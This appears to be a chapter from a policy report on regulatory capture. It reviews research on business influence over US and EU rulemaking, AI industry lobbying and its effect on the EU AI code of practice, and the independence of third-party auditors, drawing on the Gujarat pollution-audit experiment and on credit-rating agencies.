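Businesses send most of the comments on ordinary federal rules. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied almost 1,700 comments on 40 little-publicised rules from four agencies. Businesses sent 57% of them and public-interest groups 6%.

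The imbalance can be greater when rules are technical. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined 90 rules limiting toxic air pollution that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009. Each rule covered one industry, such as boat building or coke ovens, and the EPA had to base the limits on what the cleanest plants already achieved. Industry sent 81% of the comments and commented on every rule, while public-interest groups sent 4% and commented on fewer than half.

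Environmental groups almost certainly brought the lawsuits over missed deadlines that led courts to order the EPA to issue 73% of these rules. These suits are cheap and easy to win, whereas a useful comment on coke ovens takes technical work. Wagner and colleagues suspect that the deadlines may even have backfired, because an agency in a hurry depends more on the industry for information.

Major newspapers covered only 12 of the 90 rules, and those 12 drew about ten comments each from public-interest groups, compared with 1.4 for the others. But most of the articles appeared after the comment period had closed, so the groups may have attracted the coverage rather than responded to it.

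Among similar organisations, wealthier ones are more likely to comment. For the working paper *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) collected all 264,709 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US law that tightened financial regulation. They matched 52,672 of the comments to 5,869 organisations whose wealth they could measure, then compared these with similar organisations that had not commented. Banks that commented had, on average, more than three times the assets of banks that did not. Non-profits that commented averaged $98 million in assets, against $9 million for those that did not. About 12% of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 2% of credit unions and 0.2% of other non-profits.

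Campaigns can make the public's comments outnumber industry's, but industry's may still be far more detailed. Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, studied the Volcker Rule, a part of Dodd-Frank that restricts banks from trading for their own profit. When a council of regulators asked for views in 2010, it received about 8,000 letters, of which 7,316 were versions of one form letter from campaign groups. Another 515 letters from individuals averaged 86 words, while a securities industry association sent 19,500 words. Most of the individuals' letters expressed anger at the banks and gave the regulators no help in interpreting a complicated law.

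### Contacts before the draft

US courts can strike down a final rule that departs too far from the published draft, unless the agency has held another round of comments. Agencies therefore try to settle most questions before they publish the draft. The law generally does not require them to record whom they talk to while drafting. For the air pollution rules, the EPA spent nearly four years on average preparing each draft, and about a year and a half turning it into a final rule.

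The EPA logged many of its early contacts anyway, so Wagner and colleagues could compare participation at three stages.

| Stage | Industry | Public-interest groups | Industry's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the draft, per rule | 84 | 0.7 | 120 to 1 |
| Comments on the draft, per rule | 35 | 2.4 | 15 to 1 |
| Rules challenged by petition or lawsuit after publication | 16 | 11 | 1.5 to 1 |

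Both sides challenged seven of the rules in the last row. That row probably omits some challenges because the public sources Wagner and colleagues used seldom covered private settlements.

The first row leaves out another 86 exchanges per rule that followed the EPA's formal requests for information. Some companies did much more than answer questions. Wagner and colleagues quote a corporate official interviewed by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese. The official led about nine months of work on a 300-page draft regulation with technical data, which the company gave to the EPA before the agency had really begun its own work. The official thought the draft had "a tremendous impact".

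Krawiec found a similar imbalance in the meetings over the Volcker Rule. Five financial agencies published logs of their Dodd-Frank meetings, which record 449 contacts about the rule from July 2010 until the draft appeared in October 2011. Financial firms, their trade associations and their lawyers accounted for 418 of these, or 93%. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27, almost as many as the 31 for unions, campaign groups, senators and all other outsiders combined. The totals seem to count each organisation at a joint meeting separately, so there were probably fewer meetings than contacts.

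Competition between firms did not balance the advice. Hedge funds compete with banks in trading and might have welcomed limits on them, but they asked for a narrow rule because they wanted banks to keep investing in their funds. This is a reason for caution about Wagner's suggestion that agencies set rival companies against each other, since rivals may share an interest in the part of a rule that matters most.

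### Whose comments change the rule

Early research was fairly reassuring. According to Wagner and colleagues, Marissa Golden's 1998 analysis of comments covered eight federal rules, and citizens took part in five. Golden found that agencies seldom made major changes. When they did change something, they tended to side with commenters who supported the draft rather than with its critics.

Yackee and Yackee, using a larger sample, found instead that only business comments influenced the final rules. Businesses had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments.

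In the air pollution rules, commenters raised about 22 significant issues per rule, and the EPA made changes in response to about 13. Of those changes, 83% weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

By a rough estimate, most of the tilt came from commenters making more requests to weaken the rules than to strengthen them, and the rest from the EPA's response. If 11 of the 13 changes weakened the rules and the EPA accepted two-thirds of such requests, commenters made about 16 of them. That leaves about six requests to strengthen the rules, of which the EPA accepted two. If it had accepted both kinds equally often, nearly three-quarters of the changes would still have weakened the rules.

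The estimate depends on some weak data. The EPA did not usually name the commenters it was answering, so Wagner and colleagues assumed that requests to weaken a rule came from industry. They could not tell large changes from small ones, and their student coders often disagreed. For changes that favoured the public interest, agreement was only 0.36, where 1 is perfect.

Carpenter and colleagues measured a comment's influence by counting the words in phrases of at least ten words that appeared in both the comment and the final rule but not in the draft. Among banks and other companies, wealthier commenters had more of their wording in final rules. The pattern was less clear for non-profits, and organisations with more members did no better than those with fewer.

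Expertise seemed to explain much of the advantage of wealthy companies. Each legal citation in a comment went with about 14 more shared words, and every ten or so technical terms went with about one more. Campaign donations and spending on registered lobbyists explained little. A small group with the right expertise could also succeed. Occupy the SEC, a volunteer group that grew out of the Occupy Wall Street protests, pointed out that a rule covered banks' own investments but not those of their top employees. The SEC closed the gap as the group had suggested, and the comment had one of the five highest scores in the collection. An earlier study by Steven Rashin, one of the paper's co-authors, found no link between organisations' resources and their success in changing SEC rules.

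A large number of ordinary comments can affect what an agency discusses, even if they do not change the rule. Devin Judge-Lord, another co-author, reports in the concluding chapter of a separate study that agencies were more likely to add a discussion of environmental justice when many people commented or when commenters raised the subject.

Draft and final rules may also go to the White House for review, which gives lobbyists another chance to influence them. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) studied more than 1,500 reviewed rules and found that a rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public-interest groups did. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006) found that interest groups had less influence on rules that attracted attention from Congress, but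 that attention from the president made no such difference.

### Why influence is hard to prove

Companies may succeed because they are right. Technical terms and legal citations are signs of an expensive comment, but also of a well-informed one, and an agency ought to respond to good evidence. To tell whether money or good evidence explains companies' success, a researcher would need to know whether each change made the rule better. Wagner and colleagues came closest to testing this. Courts ruled on six of the air pollution rules, and environmental groups won five of the cases. In some of those five, judges criticised the EPA for protecting public health too little. The five rules had probably moved too far towards industry. But groups tend to sue where they expect to win, so the cases may not represent the other 84 rules.

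An agency may also plan its concessions. Suppose it wants a pollution limit of 10 units, publishes a draft with a limit of 5, and moves to 10 after the industry complains. A researcher would count this as a win for industry, although the agency got the limit it wanted. Wagner and colleagues doubt that this happens often. Courts consider each objection separately and give an agency no credit for compromising with industry, and an agency cannot know in advance how many objections it will face. These arguments are reasonable, but nobody has tested them against an agency's earliest private drafts.

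Shared wording is better evidence that a comment changed a rule, because an agency that had already planned a concession would have little reason to write it in a commenter's words. But both may have copied the same earlier document. Carpenter and colleagues also compared comments with the preamble, where the agency explains the rule and answers comments, so a commenter's score could rise when the agency repeats a phrase to reject it.

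*Lobbying with Lawyers* (Libgober and Carpenter, 2018) studied Federal Reserve rules under Dodd-Frank, comparing share price movements within the day for banks that had commented and banks that had not. Prices would already reflect any concession that investors expected, so a planned concession that everyone foresaw should not appear as influence. Shares in the banks that commented did better. But a bank is more likely to comment on a rule that affects it strongly, and its shares might react more for that reason alone. A higher share price also does not show that the public lost anything.

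Influence before publication causes the opposite error. If the industry had persuaded the agency to start with a limit of 10, it would have had nothing left to request, and a study of comments would find no influence. Golden's result could partly reflect this, since commenters who supported a draft may have helped to shape it. A company may also persuade an agency not to propose a rule, which leaves researchers no draft to study.

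Records of early meetings only partly solve this problem. Researchers can count the meetings but seldom have an earlier draft to compare with the published one, so Krawiec describes the Volcker Rule contacts as attempts at influence. Judging by the final rule, the side with more meetings does not always get its way. The Nation's *The Volcker Rule*, an opinion article, counts at least 111 meetings with Wall Street groups and 18 with supporters of reform, but concludes that the reformers "made a real difference". However, the article favours reform, and nobody can know how strict the rule would have been if the meetings had been balanced.

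### Publishing a log of contacts

Wagner and colleagues suggest that agencies record their contacts before a draft and after a final rule, which the EPA and the financial agencies have shown is practical. A log also captures advocacy that other disclosure laws miss. Libgober and Carpenter (2024) found in *Lawyers as Lobbyists* that exceptions in the US lobbying law let many powerful advocates describe their work as legal practice and leave it unreported. They traced this activity partly through the agencies' own records, which is a good reason to make agencies responsible for reporting rather than their visitors.

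There is less evidence that logs change anyone's behaviour. Financial firms still had 93% of the Volcker Rule contacts while the agencies were publishing their logs. The logs also varied in quality, with the Federal Reserve sometimes recording each side's arguments while other entries showed only that the parties had discussed the rule. A useful log would include what each visitor asked for, so that outsiders could compare the requests with the next draft.

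### Paying for a public advocate

If the bias in rule changes comes mostly from who asks for them, paying someone to ask on the public's behalf should help more than publicity does. Carpenter and colleagues suggest legal and technical assistance for poorer organisations, because expertise seemed to account for much of wealthy companies' success.

The longest experience with this comes from utilities. Most US states have an office that represents household customers when an electricity or gas company asks to raise prices. The office hires its own economists, demands documents from the company, questions its witnesses and can appeal against the decision. A charge on the utilities often pays for the office, so an industry can fund its critics as well as its regulator. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller compared electricity cases across states and reported in 2014 that regulators tended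 to allow lower profits where such an office existed. States that create these offices may already care more about low prices, so the offices may not explain the whole difference.

Texas has a similar office for insurance customers. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which US state regulators write model laws, has a cheaper scheme that helps selected consumer representatives attend its meetings. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor who studied insurance programmes of this kind for Carpenter and Moss's 2014 book, thought they were promising but that their success depended on their design. Travel money lets a representative speak at a meeting, but checking an insurer's figures requires staff.

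Coalitions cost less than a permanent office. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar said that agencies are especially responsive to comments from coalitions that combine different kinds of organisation. Carpenter and colleagues add that some coalitions, including those with greater resources, benefit from this more than others.

### Tripartism

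In 1991, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a stronger remedy, which they called tripartism. They argued that a regulator and a company often do better by co-operating than by fighting over every breach, but that close co-operation also makes capture easier. They would therefore add a public-interest group as a third party, with the right to see all the information the regulator has, take part in its negotiations with the company, and sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

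A company that wanted a lenient deal would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that the group could be captured, or be so hostile that it ruined useful co-operation. They proposed making its position contestable, so that a rival group could replace it if it served the public badly.

Nobody has tested the full scheme on a regulator like the EPA, but the air pollution rules show what happened when environmental groups had only one of the three rights, the right to sue. *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* (Wagner, 2012) found that courts reviewed only 8% of the rules. A group generally cannot challenge a point in court unless someone raised it in the comments. Public-interest groups had not commented on most of the rules, and the right to sue was of little use without the staff to exercise it.

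Utility advocates come closer to having all three rights and also have a budget, and the evidence for them is correspondingly better. For frontier AI, full access to information would be the hardest right to grant, because test results may include trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. The group's staff would need security clearances and a duty of confidentiality, which would limit what they could tell the public.

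### When consultation never stops

In a single comment period, the agency publishes a draft, sets a closing date and must answer the comments. Continuous consultation, such as the quarterly updates to tests that Hassabis proposes, would be more like the years before a draft is published. For the air pollution rules, industry's lead over public-interest groups was eight times as large in those years as in the comment period. The talks over drug user fees were similarly unbalanced.

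Outsiders would also have to read new comments each time the tests were updated. Reading a 600-page comment from each of four developers takes about 120 hours. If tests for each of four dangers were updated quarterly, and every update drew comments of that length, there would be 16 rounds a year and 1,920 hours of reading. That is a full-time job for one person before anyone writes a reply, while the developers' engineers would already know most of the material.

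Public attention would probably not make up the difference. Campaigners generated thousands of letters about the Volcker Rule within months of the Dodd-Frank Act, but few newspapers would cover yet another revision to an AI test. If Yackee is right that attention from Congress limits interest groups' influence, AI developers would have more influence over routine updates than over the law that created the overseer.

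Continuous contact has advantages. Testers could correct a mistake within weeks, and the EPA started more than a third of its informal correspondence with industry because it needed the information. An outside group that attended every meeting would also gain expertise, as utility advocates do, so a permanent office would suit an AI overseer better than occasional grants for comments. At IFP's cost per employee, ten staff would cost $3.5 million a year, about 4% of what IFP thinks CAISI needs for its full programme.

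Influence would also be harder to detect, because researchers would have no single draft to compare with a final rule. An overseer could fix this by saving a dated copy of each test before consulting anyone, logging every request for a change, and publishing the copy and the log once the test was no longer in use. Researchers could then check whether developers' requests succeeded more often than those of independent testers with equally good evidence.

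## Who has been consulted on AI rules so far

Few AI rules are old enough to study the way researchers have studied air pollution limits or bank regulation. The evidence on AI comes mainly from interviews, news reports, lobbying papers and official filings. It shows fairly clearly what companies have asked for and how they gained access to officials, but it is much harder to establish whether they changed the rules.

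### What policy experts noticed

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with people at American universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel | Interviews that named it | Example |
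|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would cost the US its lead over China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university research |
| Information management | 9 | Publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to prominent executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
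| Donations and gifts | 4 | Supporting candidates who oppose regulation |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending many comments on a voluntary federal framework |

The ranking partly reflects what outsiders can see. A think-tank researcher hears industry arguments every day but would seldom hear about a private threat. The sample was small and not random, and the list may have prompted some answers. Only one interviewee mentioned the flood of paper that Wagner describes, perhaps because the US had no binding rules on general-purpose AI for companies to target in this way.

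Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy. They also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would often have disagreed about whether a particular rule served the public.

### What counts of news reports measure

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They chose 25 articles at random from a set that researchers had collected while discussing capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025.

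Two researchers labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, partly agreed on 44, and had no mechanism in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label they could not agree on. Another pair might have reached quite different totals.

The results also depended on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters ones, which is a reason not to treat either figure as a measure of how common lobbying is.

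Several of the 27 mechanisms would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. For example, a company that ignores copyright law breaks a rule without changing it, and an executive who complains publicly about unfair rules may not persuade anyone.

News reports are better evidence of attempts than of outcomes because reporters usually cover a meeting or donation when it happens, while the decision may come a year later or not at all. Several articles can describe one campaign, and a successful private meeting may produce no article. Birhane and colleagues accept that their study does not measure the extent or causes of capture. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency goes further than the counts support.

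### Comments to the US government

Written comments offer a more complete record. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They excluded about three-quarters as too short to have much substance, most of them written by individuals. Removing duplicates and other unsuitable files left 2,664 comments. Businesses sent 709 of these, or 27%, more than any other group. Trade associations were counted separately, so industry's full share was larger.

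Tran and colleagues then used a language model to find the sources that each comment cited. Comments from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length, and university comments cited about eight times as many research articles. Trade associations cited about three times as many legal sources as businesses did, which suggests that companies may leave the legal argument to their associations.

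This somewhat weakens the idea that AI companies overwhelm officials with evidence in public comments. But a company can submit pages of its own test data without citing anyone, which the study did not measure. The study also could not test whether any comment changed a rule, since many of the requests have not yet led to a rule.

The best-known request for comments came in February 2025, when the White House asked what its AI Action Plan should contain and received more than 10,000 responses. Tran and colleagues reproduce two almost identical letters, from an animator and a small-business owner, protesting against the special treatment under copyright law that OpenAI and Google had requested in their own comments on the plan.

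Nobody seems to have matched all the comments systematically with the final plan, which the White House published in July 2025. A few requests are easy to check by hand, and the results are mixed:

- **Copyright.** The plan did not mention the changes that OpenAI and Google wanted.
- **State laws.** OpenAI wanted relief from state AI rules. The plan told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award certain funds, which is much less than an exemption.
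- **Testing.** Anthropic wanted the government to keep testing models for national security risks, and the plan gave this work to CAISI.

Even the matches are weak evidence of influence, because the administration already favoured lighter regulation. It had cancelled President Biden's main order on AI before it asked for comments.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU has consulted companies more continuously than the US has while writing its rules. Its AI Act sets general duties for developers of general-purpose models and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies can show that they comply with the Act by following it.

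The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a web page from March 2025, describes how the code was drafted. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting in September 2024, including developers, other companies, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. They could comment on each draft at meetings or in writing within two weeks.

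Developers of general-purpose models also had four separate workshops with the experts by the end of March 2025. The Commission said this was because these companies were the code's "main addressees". That is a fair reason to consult them more often, since they would have to carry out the measures and knew which ones were practical, but it does not explain why nobody else could listen.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, gives a much less flattering account. It draws on lobbying papers and interviews with participants, some of them anonymous. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees to the developers' workshops, which implies that the list had a little over 30 names. About 350 other organisations had no access. Participants said the AI Office never sent them the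 workshop minutes it had promised.

In the general meetings, participants could not speak or post comments. They had to submit questions in advance through a polling app, and the AI Office normally considered the ten with the most votes. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and a participant said officials told them to expect only minor changes. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. Both complaints can be true, because developers had fewer seats in the large meetings but more time with the people writing the code.

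#### What changed between drafts

The second draft appeared in December 2024, the third in March 2025 and the final code in July. The third draft was weaker than the second on several subjects, but the final code did not keep all of those changes.

| Subject | Before the third draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers had to assess | Optional, unless foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced abilities | Not among the four risks every signatory must assess, but developers must consider harm to fundamental rights when looking for others |
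| Copyright in data obtained from others | Developers had to check it | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain information about it | No separate measure |
| Uses of a model that infringe copyright | Prohibited | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output | Developers must prohibit them in their terms of use and add technical safeguards |

Corporate Europe Observatory obtained papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU member states. Both asked, in identical words, for discrimination to become an optional risk, and the third draft made that change. The two companies may have agreed on their position, or both may have copied a trade association's text.

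The report also criticised the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, the lead consultancy, had helped Microsoft promote its AI assistant to French companies. Accenture, which works with several large model developers, had bought another of the consultancies, Intellera. The third, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had Microsoft, Google and Meta as paying members. According to people involved, the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. An unfavourable summary could have weakened a critic's argument, although nobody has shown that this happened. A professor of public management whom the group consulted said that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest.

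The Commission did not reply to the two groups before they published the report in April 2025. In June they took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports their claim that the Commission had still not responded by then. The Commission's public account, written before the allegations, calls the process "inclusive and transparent" and does not address the consultants or the missing minutes.

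In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati accused the European Commission, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, of giving a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the drafting.

#### How signatories are consulted now

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which had threatened not to sign unless the code changed, is not on the list.

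The signatories now meet in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a July 2026 session that dealt partly with "marginal-risk" clauses. These provisions in a company's safety policy may let it go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has released an unsafe one. The AI Office said companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

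A regulator's interpretation of such a clause could matter as much as the wording of the code. Yet the taskforce consists of the companies that would benefit from a loose interpretation, and outsiders learn about the discussion afterwards from a short summary.

### Was the code captured?

The code is a good case for Carpenter and Moss's test because the AI Act provides a benchmark for the public interest. The Act counts foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, which include protection from discrimination, as a possible systemic risk. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act expressed "grave concern" that the drafts were weakening it.

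The benchmark is less clear than their letter suggests. The Act also limits systemic risks to those that are "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and the third draft used the same phrase to define when developers must check for discrimination. Simple software can discriminate too, so the experts may have thought the Act required the change.

There is stronger evidence that the code moved towards the companies on discrimination and copyright, and their own papers show that they wanted this and worked for it. But nobody has published the experts' reasons or a full record of the developers' workshops. Other pressures pushed in the same direction. The Commission was trying to make Europe more competitive, and Euronews (2025) reports that the US government sent it a letter opposing the code. But the final copyright chapter restored one of the prohibitions that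 the third draft had weakened.

The companies probably influenced the code, but the evidence does not prove capture. The most useful missing evidence is the drafters' reasons. The case for capture would be much stronger if they had written that they were softening a measure they thought necessary so that Google or Meta would sign. A voluntary code achieves little if the main developers refuse to join, so its drafters are tempted to make such concessions, and SAFA would face the same temptation.

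A similar dispute concerns the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several EU digital laws that also postponed some of the AI Act's duties. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll back of digital rights* compares the Commission's proposals with the positions of large technology companies and their associations. The comparison cannot show that these companies and associations caused the changes, because the heads of more than 40 European companies had also asked for a delay.

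### European standards committees

The AI Act relies on technical standards as well as the code. For high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, two private European standards organisations are writing the detailed requirements through a joint committee. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers.

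In January 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that about 55% of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. Membership is only a rough guide to influence, because consultants may have clients outside the technology industry, and national standards bodies, not individual members, cast the formal votes on a finished standard. But members write the text, and companies can more easily afford to pay someone to attend meetings for years.

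An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that some companies might be deliberately delaying the work of standards bodies. Late standards were one of the Commission's reasons for postponing the duties on high-risk systems, so a company that wanted a delay could have gained from slowing the committee down. There is no proof that any company did so, and committees that work by consensus are often slow. This one also had few earlier standards to build on.

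### Lobbying money

US law requires companies to report each quarter how much they spend on federal lobbying. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cites Bloomberg's figures, puts Meta's total for 2025 at $26.29 million, more than any other company in any industry. Amazon spent $17.89 million, Google's parent Alphabet $13.10 million, Microsoft $9.36 million and Nvidia $4.9 million.

The specialist AI developers spend less on lobbying, but their budgets are growing quickly. Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million (Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI spent $1.2 million (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic spent more in those six months than in the whole of 2025. Its lobbyists met members of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department,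 which houses CAISI, to discuss subjects including export controls and AI safety standards (Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026).

These reports list the subjects a company lobbied on without dividing the money between them, so Meta's total includes work on privacy, taxes and online content as well as AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) instead counts what lobbying firms earned from AI-related work, almost $130 million in 2025. That figure covers clients of every kind but excludes companies' own staff. Neither total includes advocacy that lawyers can describe as legal practice.

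The filings are better evidence of who can afford to be present. Fortune (2026) reports that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. SOMO, a research group that campaigns against corporate power, estimates in *Innovation or irrelevance* that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over €35 million in 2025 to influence EU technology rules.

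### Campaigns that companies lost

Companies do not always get the rules they want, even with lobbying money and access to policymakers. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly pressed the Senate to keep the ban. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed it, as did Anthropic. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

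This episode fails the second step of the test for capture because, although companies clearly acted, the law did not move towards them. Supporters of the ban also argued that it served the public interest because one national rule would be better than 50 different ones. After the defeat, in December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the companies a second chance that a study of the Senate vote alone would have missed.

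The industry's supporters have also spent heavily on elections through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Sledge (2026) tracked this spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, using federal election records. The two largest networks were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future opposes strict AI rules and got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI. Public First supports AI safeguards and received $20 million from Anthropic.

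The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's analysis. That is almost nine times what Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year. About $21.3 million went on a single Democratic primary in New York, for or against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI safety bill. Bores lost, but the $21.3 million includes money from both sides, so it does not show how much the bill's opponents spent or whether their spending decided the result.

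Leading the Future spent more cautiously in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on those races and had $34 million in cash across its network. It had also sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this practice breaks federal disclosure rules, and the practice could make the published totals harder to trace to their source.

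*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it had an interest in saying so, and candidates lose for many reasons. The winners have not yet voted on a federal AI law, and that vote will be a better test of how much the spending influenced policy.

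## Changing who picks and pays the examiner

If Congress passes a federal AI law, it will have to decide who chooses and pays the examiners who test the models. A company that hires its own examiner can replace a strict one with a lenient one. A law could take that choice away from companies and still have the industry fund the examiners. Economists have tested a version of this idea with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

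### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The regulator can disqualify an auditor for false reports, and no firm may audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

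Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 factories, most of them textile plants. They randomly placed 233 under a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers drew each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the result.
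2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, whatever they reported. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees, which was less than proper measurements usually cost.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. Auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

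Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat checks found that only 41% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

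Factories under the new system then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. The reduction was clearest for water pollution and came mainly from the dirtiest factories. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so they had the most to fear from honest reports. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Part of the estimated reduction was due to a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and limiting their influence lowered the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

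The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package and had too few factories to test each separately. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which hints that pay mattered, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at old-system factories after a repeat check on one of their clients, which suggests that checking had an effect of its own.

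Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others to be effective. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would attract business even with some repeat checks. Without repeat readings, a factory could secretly pay even an auditor it had not chosen.

The design also had advantages that an AI overseer might lack. Pollution has agreed methods of measurement, and more than 30 audit firms took part each year. The regulator also had real power, and had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the study. The researchers raised the money for the central pool, so the experiment did not test whether an industry would pay into such a pool without trying to control it.

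### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors paid for the ratings until about 1970, when the agencies began charging the issuers, the companies whose bonds they rated.

Moody's started charging bond issuers a few years before Standard & Poor's (S&P) did, which let researchers compare the two agencies' ratings. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie reported in 2012 that while only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds. After S&P started charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match. The rise was concentrated among bonds that gave S&P more reason to please the issuer, such as those likely to bring higher fees.

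Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies that point the same way. One compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. The other looked at a single agency's ratings of complex debt securities, and found that the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the team handling new business. The difference between the two teams predicted later downgrades.

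These studies are good evidence that a rating can be biased when the issuer pays for it, but they do not prove that having investors pay would solve the problem. Once a rating becomes public, investors can use it without paying. Some may also want generous ratings, because banks and insurers can often hold less capital against highly rated bonds.

Concern for reputation may keep an issuer-paid rating agency fairly honest when it has thousands of small clients. But in the market for mortgage securities before 2008, a few large banks brought the agencies a great deal of repeat business. Examiners of frontier AI would have even fewer potential clients.

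In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to complex securities, so that issuers could no longer choose their own. The final Dodd-Frank Act only required the SEC to study the idea and consider adopting it, and the SEC never put it into practice.

### An inspector for auditors

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it was also auditing, and overlooked signs of fraud. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect auditors' work, but it let companies keep choosing their auditors.

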